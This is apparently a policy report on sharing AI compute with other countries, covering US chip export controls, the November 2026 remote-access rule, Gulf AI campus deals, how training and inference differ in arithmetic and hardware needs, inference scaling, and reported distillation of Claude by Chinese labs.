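In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building it. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the project's machines. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

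HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its arrangement with Together AI, an American cloud company, is for a 250-megawatt site. Together AI sells access to open models, fine-tuning and whole clusters of GPUs, so it is hard to tell from the site's size what customers will do there.

The United States controls these projects mainly through chip licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so each company's allowance was about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the world total. The department did not announce any ban on training.

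The terms have changed twice since then. A headline dated 10 July 2026 on BIS's web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* announces eased export controls for the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS introduced a new licence requirement for the country in November, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. An Emirati company that isn't preapproved therefore has to apply for a licence.

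This gives Washington strong leverage over the campus while it is growing, because a data centre that needs new chips every year depends on keeping its licences. Washington has less leverage over chips that are already in Abu Dhabi, and cutting them off would also hurt OpenAI and Oracle, which have customers to serve from there.

### Packages for friendly countries

The Gulf deals were negotiated one at a time, but the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to offer something similar in preselected packages. Groups of companies propose packages, the Commerce Secretary selects some of them, and the government promotes those to foreign buyers.

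*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium keeps a complete package ready for sale. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one opportunity and supplies only the parts that the deal needs. Approved consortia may get faster review of their export licences, priority for federal credit, and help from American diplomats.

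A complete export package has five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that at least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States. Each proposal must also name a target country or bloc and the foreign competitors there. It counts in a proposal's favour if American involvement could turn a buyer in that market away from Chinese technology. This criterion applies CNAS's argument about allies and customers.

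The programme is only now reaching specific deals. The Commerce Department had chosen the first 33 packages and would take applications for particular export opportunities from 30 November, according to a report of 17 November by the Chinese news agency Cailian (2026), *美国启动AI出口计划*. A new office, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the primary gateway for these exports, will handle them. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

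The published criteria cover export controls, end use and cybersecurity, but not whether the buyer may train models. An on-demand consortium could presumably design a package for inference alone, with chips suited to it and a contract that forbids training. The programme doesn't require this, and a seller that added such a term would make its product less attractive.

The State Department started Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UAE and India. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that a programme to speed up this trade followed in August 2026. Membership doesn't entitle a country to compute or guarantee easy access to chips. Singapore and the UAE are both members, but they became subject to new licence requirements in November.

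Companies also run schemes. Through OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, OpenAI offers to help governments build data centres in their own countries and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. In return, it asks partner countries to invest in its wider network of data centres, including those in the United States. Stargate UAE was the programme's first project.

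OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models under this scheme. Citizens who use the local ChatGPT get only inference, because that is all the product offers. The partner government hasn't promised not to train models, and it could do so on any other machines it has.

### China and the United Nations

China offers developing countries less hardware than the United States sells them. In September 2024, it promised workshops and cooperation on AI in a capacity-building plan. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai and released an action plan that called for help with digital infrastructure in the Global South. Neither plan commits China to providing a specific amount of compute.

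The Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei sell cloud services in Asia and the Middle East on commercial terms. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which recipients can run on whatever chips they have. The weights may be the more useful offer for now, since China is short of advanced chips and can give away weights without losing anything it needs for its own work.

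The United Nations can convene governments but has almost no compute to share. In 2024, its advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries get access to computing power, data and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres later put the target at $3 billion. If the fund spent all of that on chips at $40,000 each, it could buy 75,000, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but neither allocates compute.

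### From chip licences to the diffusion rule

The rules that matter most for sharing compute are American, and the older ones apply to physical chips. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened the limits several times.

Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" if that entity or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This report calls such entities restricted companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS restated the requirement on 31 May 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing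 Items* (2026) notes that BIS also said genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a more ambitious rule, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close partners with few restrictions, China and other embargoed states with almost no access, and all other countries, with limits on how much compute they could import. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. Those controls applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

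The rule's stated purpose was to give trusted destinations access to the most advanced models and to "the large clusters of advanced computing integrated circuits necessary to train them", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But the licence requirement depended on the chip and the destination, so a country in the middle group would have used up its quota just as fast if it had wanted the chips only to run a chatbot.

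Companies were supposed to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies as background. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, so for eighteen months it remained in the regulations while exporters had to guess which parts of it mattered.

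### Training for Chinese customers

On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, BIS also published guidance warning that a supplier might need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign cloud company that would use them for "training of AI models" on behalf of a party headquartered in China or another restricted country. The supplier needed a licence only if it knew about this use and knew that the model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence.

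This guidance is one of the few American documents that single out training. It would not have applied to a Singaporean cloud company serving an existing model to a Chinese shopping site. Even for training, it applied only if the supplier knew of a military or weapons use, which is hard to prove for a general-purpose model.

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship any goods, software or technology to the customer. Cloud companies had relied on that view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy an Nvidia chip could apparently rent one lawfully in Malaysia.

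Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of American AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, according to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A billing address doesn't prove where the chips went, so those figures are only suggestive.

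The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Officials find the rental business hard to supervise because a warehouse of chips can be a lawful cloud service or a stop on a smuggling route, and the sale paperwork looks much the same in either case.

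### H200 sales to China

While the US government worried about rentals, it relaxed the rules on selling some chips directly to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. BIS had previously refused such applications by default.

The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps most with inference. A government that wanted to let China run models but not train them might well have started with such a chip. The rule doesn't try to do that. The licence terms in the Federal Register text are about supply, customers and security:

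- Sales to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total amount of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The exporter must show that production for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers.
- The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to "prevent unauthorized remote access to unauthorized parties".
- Each shipment must undergo testing in the United States before it leaves.

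The rules also bar military users and uses, but a Chinese company with a licence for H200s may train on them as much as it likes.

The 50% cap depends on American purchases of the same chip, so the ceiling for China stops rising once American customers move on to newer models. Little trade has followed. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

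### The remote-access rule

On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule aimed at the rental business. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule took effect the same day, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for restricted companies. To get a chip's total processing performance, BIS multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 manages about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of roughly 16,000. The threshold is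 therefore

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Training a frontier model in a reasonable time takes far more than 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used as its marker. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the diffusion rule allowed more than twice as much in a single order without a licence.

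Chinese companies can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading their work over several sites, because BIS counts the combined capacity of data centres that share work. To use the 1.2 million H100s that ChinaTalk estimates, they would need about 1,600 unlinked data centres, each below the threshold.

### What data centres must find out

Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" under American export law already includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier that doesn't ask is therefore in a worse position than one that asks and gets an honest answer.

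The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for Thai customers and later rents a large part of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Whoever has the hardware must get the licence, even if someone else imported it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must warn their customers about this requirement when they sell the chips.

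Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", according to wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. The threat is realistic because a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers. But it also reflects how little BIS can do about chips it has already allowed to be exported.

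BIS claims that part of this was already illegal. It says the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule covered cases in which a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. It invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats the claim as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past projects contestable. Such doubts are understandable, since BIS had been telling cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export.

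Nvidia has adopted the same 50% threshold in its own contracts. NDTV Profit reports that the company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. According to The Standard, it will also require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking software. Because Nvidia is such a dominant supplier, it can impose terms on most of the cloud industry, and faster than a government can.

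### Consequences for other recipients

BIS wrote the rule with China in mind, but it affects many countries that have no dispute with the United States. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. BIS may add other countries later.

Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. So a Brazilian university that wants to buy its own cluster has to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company can import the same chips to São Paulo and rent them to the university. This pushes the five countries to rely on foreign operators instead of owning chips, which works against any of their governments that want compute to become less dependent.

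The restricted countries include some of the poorest in the world, whose companies come under the same remote-access control as Chinese ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti alongside China, Iran and North Korea.

The 285 GPUs that would cover Gitau's estimate for the whole of Africa are well below the threshold of 750 H100s, if the chips are similar. A development agency could therefore rent that many to Congolese start-ups without a licence. But by WilmerHale's reading, BIS counts all restricted companies at a data centre together, so the agency would do well to choose one without large Chinese customers.

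### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule may not survive in its present form. In effect, BIS is claiming the power to regulate a service, but the agency's founding statute is about exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS also describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

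A proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate "remote access" to controlled items in addition to their export, and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. Several lawmakers want to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors.

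Although BIS has acted without the bill, the bill would put the November rule on firmer legal ground and could extend control to places the rule doesn't seem to reach. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement concerns hardware that goes to a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule, because no chips leave the United States.

A January 2024 proposal from the Commerce Department would have covered part of that gap. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government about transactions that could result in "the training of a large AI model" with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule.

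### Is any of this limited to inference?

None of the arrangements above has enforceable terms that limit a recipient to inference. EuroHPC encourages training, the Gulf licences and the American packages allow it, and OpenAI's customers get only inference because that is how OpenAI sells access. So far, only proposals such as Justen's include a condition that allows a recipient to use chips for inference but forbids training on them.

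Some American documents treat training as a special concern, but the rules in force are mostly based on the number of chips and who is using them.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of training and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chips sent to or for restricted companies | In force | No difference |
| Diffusion rule (January 2025) | Not enforced from May 2025; rescinded in November 2026 | No difference for chips; the weight controls used training compute to decide which models were covered |
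| Guidance on training for Chinese parties (May 2025) | Overtaken in large part by the remote-access rule | Covers training only, and only for certain military or weapons uses |
| H200 licence terms (January 2026) | In force, with little trade | No difference |
| Customer-identification rule for cloud companies (proposed January 2024) | Apparently never made final | Identity checks for all foreign customers; reports on large training runs only |
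| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; pending in the Senate | Would leave BIS to decide |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Covers both, with an exception for recommender systems |

The rules are moving away from distinguishing between training and inference. The 2025 guidance was about training and did not affect anyone serving a finished model to a Chinese company. The 2026 rule applies to compute above the threshold, whatever it is used for. It also covers indirect arrangements, in which a data centre rents to an acceptable customer who is "training SI models for" a restricted company or "providing SI models to" one, as Holland & Knight quotes it. The second phrase would seem to cover a Singaporean firm that rents thousands of GPUs and sells a Chinese bank access to a model running on them, even though the bank never trains anything.

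BIS may have had good reasons for this. It is much easier to establish who a customer is than what the customer's machines are computing, and a ban on training alone would have required someone to tell training from inference. BIS may also be worried about what Chinese companies can do with inference. A provider that wanted to offer a restricted company large-scale access for inference only would now need a licence, just as it would for training.

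The exception for recommender systems is the closest current law comes to permitting compute for a specific kind of work. A data centre may provide restricted companies with any amount of compute if they use it only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app. The definition excludes systems that generate new content, such as chatbots and coding tools.

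The exception depends on what the system is for, and it appears to let a company train its recommender as well as run it. It would still raise much the same practical problem as an inference-only condition, because the GPUs that rank videos for a Chinese social media company could be used overnight to train a language model. To use the exception, the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS online, including what the customer has promised to run. Someone would then have to inspect the machines, or at least the data centre's records, to find out whether the customer kept that promise.

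## How does running a model differ from training one?

Training and inference share most of their arithmetic. In both, chips multiply lists of numbers that represent tokens by the model's weights to estimate which token comes next. In training, the chips then use the result to change the weights, which stay fixed during inference.

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps, often millions of them, and each step uses a fresh batch of text. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, a batch was about 4 million tokens, according to How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.) A step has four parts:

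1. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software works out a "loss", which is high if the model thought the actual next token unlikely.
2. In the backward pass, the chips go from the last layer to the first and calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.
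3. The chips exchange gradients. Several groups of chips usually hold copies of the model and work on different parts of the batch, so their gradients differ, and they have to average them over the network.
4. A program called the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. All the copies make the same change, so they stay identical.

Then the next batch begins. After the last step, the developer saves the weights, and these are the finished model.

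### One inference request

An inference request starts with a prompt. The chips run all of its tokens through the model together, in a stage called prefill. They save some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that they don't have to process the same text again.

The software then picks the first token of the reply from the model's probabilities and feeds that token back in to get the next one. It repeats this step until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The chips can process a 500-token prompt in one pass through the model, but a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes, one after another.

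When the reply is complete, the chips can discard the cache. The model is exactly as it was before the request.

### Counting the arithmetic

In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. During the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* FLOP per token.

The backward pass costs twice as much. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this from a single layer with input *A*, weights *B* and output *C* = *AB*. To go backward through the layer, the chips have to do two matrix multiplications, each as large as the original one:

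gradient for *B* = *A*ᵀ × (gradient for *C*)

gradient for *A* = (gradient for *C*) × *B*ᵀ

The optimizer needs the gradient for *B* to update the weights. The chips need the gradient for *A* to continue to the layer before. Over the whole model, this comes to 4*N* FLOP per token, in addition to the 2*N* of the forward pass. For *D* training tokens, the totals are

training ≈ 6*ND* FLOP

inference ≈ 2*N* FLOP per token.

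These approximations leave out part of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that this part uses no weights, so a count based on weights misses it. The computation it requires grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that in training a large model it overtakes the rest of the arithmetic only at around 64,000 tokens, so the formulas work well for ordinary documents but less well for very long ones.

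The formulas also need adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights to process each token. For these models, *N* is the number of weights used per token, though the chips still need enough memory to hold all of them.

### A cluster of 10,000 chips

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak. The cluster then performs

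10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

which the cluster can do in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is 2.5 million steps of 0.6 seconds each.

*How To Scale Your Model* does the same calculation for Llama 3 70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens and needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that training would take 44 days on 8,960 TPUs, each slightly less than half as fast as the chips in this example.

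Ten thousand H100s are only about 0.06% of the world's AI compute. G42's US licence allows it to buy chips equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, which could finish the training run in two days. A data centre at the BIS rule's threshold of 750 H100s would need about 230 days. The model would be useful but probably not at the frontier, since training to the diffusion rule's marker of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months.

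Once the model exists, the same cluster can run it. At 40% utilisation, it could process

4 × 10^18 / (2 × 10^11) = 20 million tokens per second.

So in 17 days the owner could either train the model or put 30 trillion tokens through it.

### Why generating text is slower

The figure of 20 million tokens per second is realistic for reading prompts but much too high for writing replies, because a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every pass through the model. When the chip reads a prompt, a step called prefill, it fetches the weights once and uses them on hundreds or thousands of tokens, but when it writes a reply, it has to fetch them all again for each token.

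How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* analyzes a Google chip, the TPU v5e, which can do about 240 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs two FLOP per token. The chip therefore has to apply each weight to at least 240 tokens at a time, or its arithmetic units will be idle while it reads from memory. Since each reply supplies only one token per pass, the provider would have to generate 240 replies at once.

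That many replies may not fit in memory, because each one has its own KV cache. For Llama 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion weights, the cache for 8,192 tokens of text takes up 6.7 gigabytes, so four such caches need more memory than the model.

The textbook calculates the best possible speed for this model on eight TPUs. With eight replies in progress, each with a full cache, the chips could generate 659 tokens per second, roughly 1% of the 60,000 or so that their arithmetic units could in principle handle. Making the cache five times smaller, as later Llama models do, leaves room for 64 replies and raises the speed to 3,757 tokens per second, still only about 6% of the peak. The percentage would be higher for shorter texts and for bulk jobs in which nobody is waiting for an answer.

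If the 10,000-chip cluster generated text at 4% of its peak instead of 40%, it would produce 2 million tokens per second. That is about 170 billion tokens a day, or 170 million replies of 1,000 tokens each. A recipient country of 20 million people could give everyone eight such replies a day.

More chips let a provider serve more users but do little to speed up a single reply. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the speed at which providers can serve a dense model rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so a chip with eight times the bandwidth would only about double the speed. Spreading the model over more chips helps until communication delays between chips take up most of the time.

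### Memory

Training needs far more memory than inference. To train a 13-billion-weight model, the chips might hold 40 gigabytes of weights, 100 gigabytes of records for the optimizer, and 2,500 gigabytes of intermediate results that they save from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To run the same model, they need 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus the KV caches. (Both sets of figures come from How To Scale Your Model.)

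A provider that keeps a recipient's allotment small slows training but does not make it impossible. Developers can spread the memory load over many chips, or process the batch in smaller pieces. By the textbook's estimate, 225 TPUs have enough memory to train Llama 3 70B with its full batch size, but the run would take 1,752 days, or almost five years.

### Communication between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so engineers split them across several, which have to pass intermediate results to each other as each token goes through the layers. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) notes that inference needs much the same exchanges as the forward pass of training. In training, the copies of the model also have to combine their gradients. In the example above, each copy produces 100 billion gradients per step, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, to be combined with the other copies' gradients every 0.6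 seconds.

Inference messages are much smaller than training messages. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) gives a few megabytes for a typical exchange in a mixture-of-experts model. Inference messages still have to arrive quickly, because the chips can't start on the next token until they have finished the current one. According to *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), inference is sensitive to delay, while training depends on how much data the network can carry in total.

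Inference also doesn't require the whole cluster to work together. At two bytes per weight, the 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s. The owner could run the 10,000 chips as 1,250 separate servers that never exchange data. Training the model in 17 days would require fast links between all 10,000 chips.

Old or cheap hardware can be good enough for inference but unsuitable for large-scale training. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system that serves a 70-billion-weight model on second-hand GPUs costing $60 each. Its designers don't recommend it for training, partly because the links between the old GPUs carry a third as much data as those between H100s. Reliability also matters more in training. A chip failure during inference means some users have to repeat their requests, but one partway through a weeks-long training run may force the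 developer to return to an earlier saved version and redo the work done since.

### Regularity over time

A training run repeats the same step, with all the chips calculating at full power and then pausing together to exchange gradients. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting power supplies from the resulting swings in power demand, reports that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95% within a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds.

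During inference, a chip switches between prefill, which uses a lot of power, generation, which uses less, and waiting for the next request. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a data centre's power demand from these changes, which depend on how many requests arrive and when. Users send many requests during the day and few at night, while a training run continues regardless. An inspector could measure the effects of differences like these, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, test whether software can use them to recognise training.

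### The same chips can do both

Despite these differences, training a model and running one use the same machines. Forward and backward passes both consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so any chip flexible enough for general AI work can do both, and the customer only has to load different software to switch.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster that its operator can use for either training or running models. The engineers planned its power supply around pre-training because that is the most demanding job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that a customer can likewise use an allotment of rented chips for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a model. The provider's bill for chip-hours would be the same in each case.

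A provider could choose hardware that is better suited to inference, with plenty of memory but slow links between servers. That would make large training runs inefficient, but the recipient could still do smaller ones.

### Weights last, access doesn't

The policy case for the limit depends on what the recipient keeps when access ends. After 17 days of training, the recipient in the example has the trained model in a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. It can copy the file, take it home and run the model on a single eight-chip server. Cutting off the cluster on day 18 would not get the file back. If the recipient had spent the 17 days on inference, it would keep the text and code the model produced, but the service would stop.

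*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. In this analogy, a provider that offers only inference is lending out its printing press and can withdraw access to it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a wider reason to pay attention to training. Governments can find, count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, but a trained model is much harder to control. A single copy runs on relatively little compute, its owner can send it to anyone, and thieves can steal it. The paper concludes that rules on how people use models can't prevent the worst harms without rules on how developers build them.

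This is a good argument for watching large training runs in general, but a weaker one for limiting a particular recipient to inference, because the recipient can already run many capable public models. If one of those is better than anything the recipient could train with its allotment, a ban on training gives the provider little protection. The ban matters more when the allotment is large enough to train a model the recipient couldn't otherwise get.

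Even a provider that allows training keeps some leverage, because weights go out of date and the recipient will need compute to train its next model.

### Which objections does the limit answer?

An inference limit mostly addresses providers' fears about new models. It does much less about the cost of sharing, and it makes recipients more dependent. The table covers the main objections to sharing compute, assuming the recipient keeps to the limit.

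| Objection to sharing | Does an inference limit answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient trains a model on shared chips, leaves the agreement and keeps the model | Fully | The shared chips produce no new weights |
| More developers compete at the frontier and cut corners on safety | Partly | The recipient can't train on the shared chips, but it can move its everyday inference there and free its own chips for training |
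| A large allotment shifts power to the recipient | Partly | The provider can end the service, but until then the recipient can use it for military or economic advantage |
| Recipients use existing models for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons | Not at all | All of this is inference |
| Recipients retrain models to remove their safeguards | Partly | They can do it elsewhere and run the altered model on the shared chips |
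| Markets would provide access anyway | Not at all | Commercial rentals usually come with fewer restrictions |
| The provider loses chips that it could use itself | Not at all | A chip is just as busy running a model for someone else |
| Those who would pay for sharing gain too little | Partly | They risk less of their lead, but the chips cost the same |
| The chips stand idle for lack of power and skills | Partly | Running a model takes fewer skills, but the chips still need electricity |
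| The recipient becomes dependent and open to coercion | Not at all | It can't use the compute to build a replacement for what it rents |

The limit also hurts recipients that aren't trying to compete at the frontier, because it covers fine-tuning. Suppose a health ministry wants to adapt the 100-billion-weight model to its own language and medical guidelines, using 100 million tokens of text. This takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6*ND* formula. The 10,000-chip cluster could do it in 15 seconds, and a single eight-chip server in about five hours. A strict ban on training would rule out this fine-tuning, even though it uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

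Justen mentions a looser variant that permits training below a compute threshold, which would let the ministry go ahead. But Sastry and colleagues point out that changes made after the main training can make a model less safe while using little compute. A threshold high enough for the ministry's project would probably also let someone else remove a model's safeguards, so the provider would have to check what the recipient was training the model to do.

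## What can a recipient do with inference alone?

A recipient that keeps to an inference-only agreement produces no new weights on the shared machines, but it can still use them to get better results from a model it already has, make data for training on other machines, do AI research, or cause harm directly. The lack of new weights therefore does not establish that inference access is safe to share, although supporters of the idea infer that it does. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute governance so far as "a governance of training".

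To cover these uses, a provider could add terms that cap the volume of computation, allow only certain models, keep the outputs (or copies of them) on its own premises, or let it monitor what the recipient does. Which terms help depends on the use.

### Better results from the same weights

A model's performance depends partly on how much computation it gets for each task. It can reason for longer before it answers, which lets it try ideas and fix mistakes. The user can also run it many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. Both methods are known as inference scaling, and neither changes the model's weights.

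Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference with extra training. Counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten),

effective training = actual pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference.

Suppose a recipient uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not cover it.

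The 0.7 is rough, since the estimates behind it range from 0.5 to 1. Ord also warns that many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau, beyond which more compute is wasted. In early 2025, he doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

More recent models make much better use of extra inference compute. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents with different token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering scores by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

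AISI also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, as AISI also found in earlier tests with the security company Irregular.

More compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. A health ministry with a large allotment could therefore serve more patients, but the answers might be no better. Hackers with the same allotment could attempt harder targets.

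A cap on tokens per task would limit inference scaling directly, but only if the provider's software runs the model. A recipient that controls the software on rented machines can divide its compute between tasks as it likes. The provider can still cap total compute, so a recipient that uses 100 times as much inference per answer gets only 1% as many answers. Allowing only older models would also help, since they are less capable to begin with and gain less from extra compute.

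### Outputs as training data

A recipient can also use inference to help train a model elsewhere. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to give similar answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with only API access, and the training takes place on machines the provider can't see.

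In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, most of the activity targeted coding and tasks in which a model uses other software. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning on its own models.

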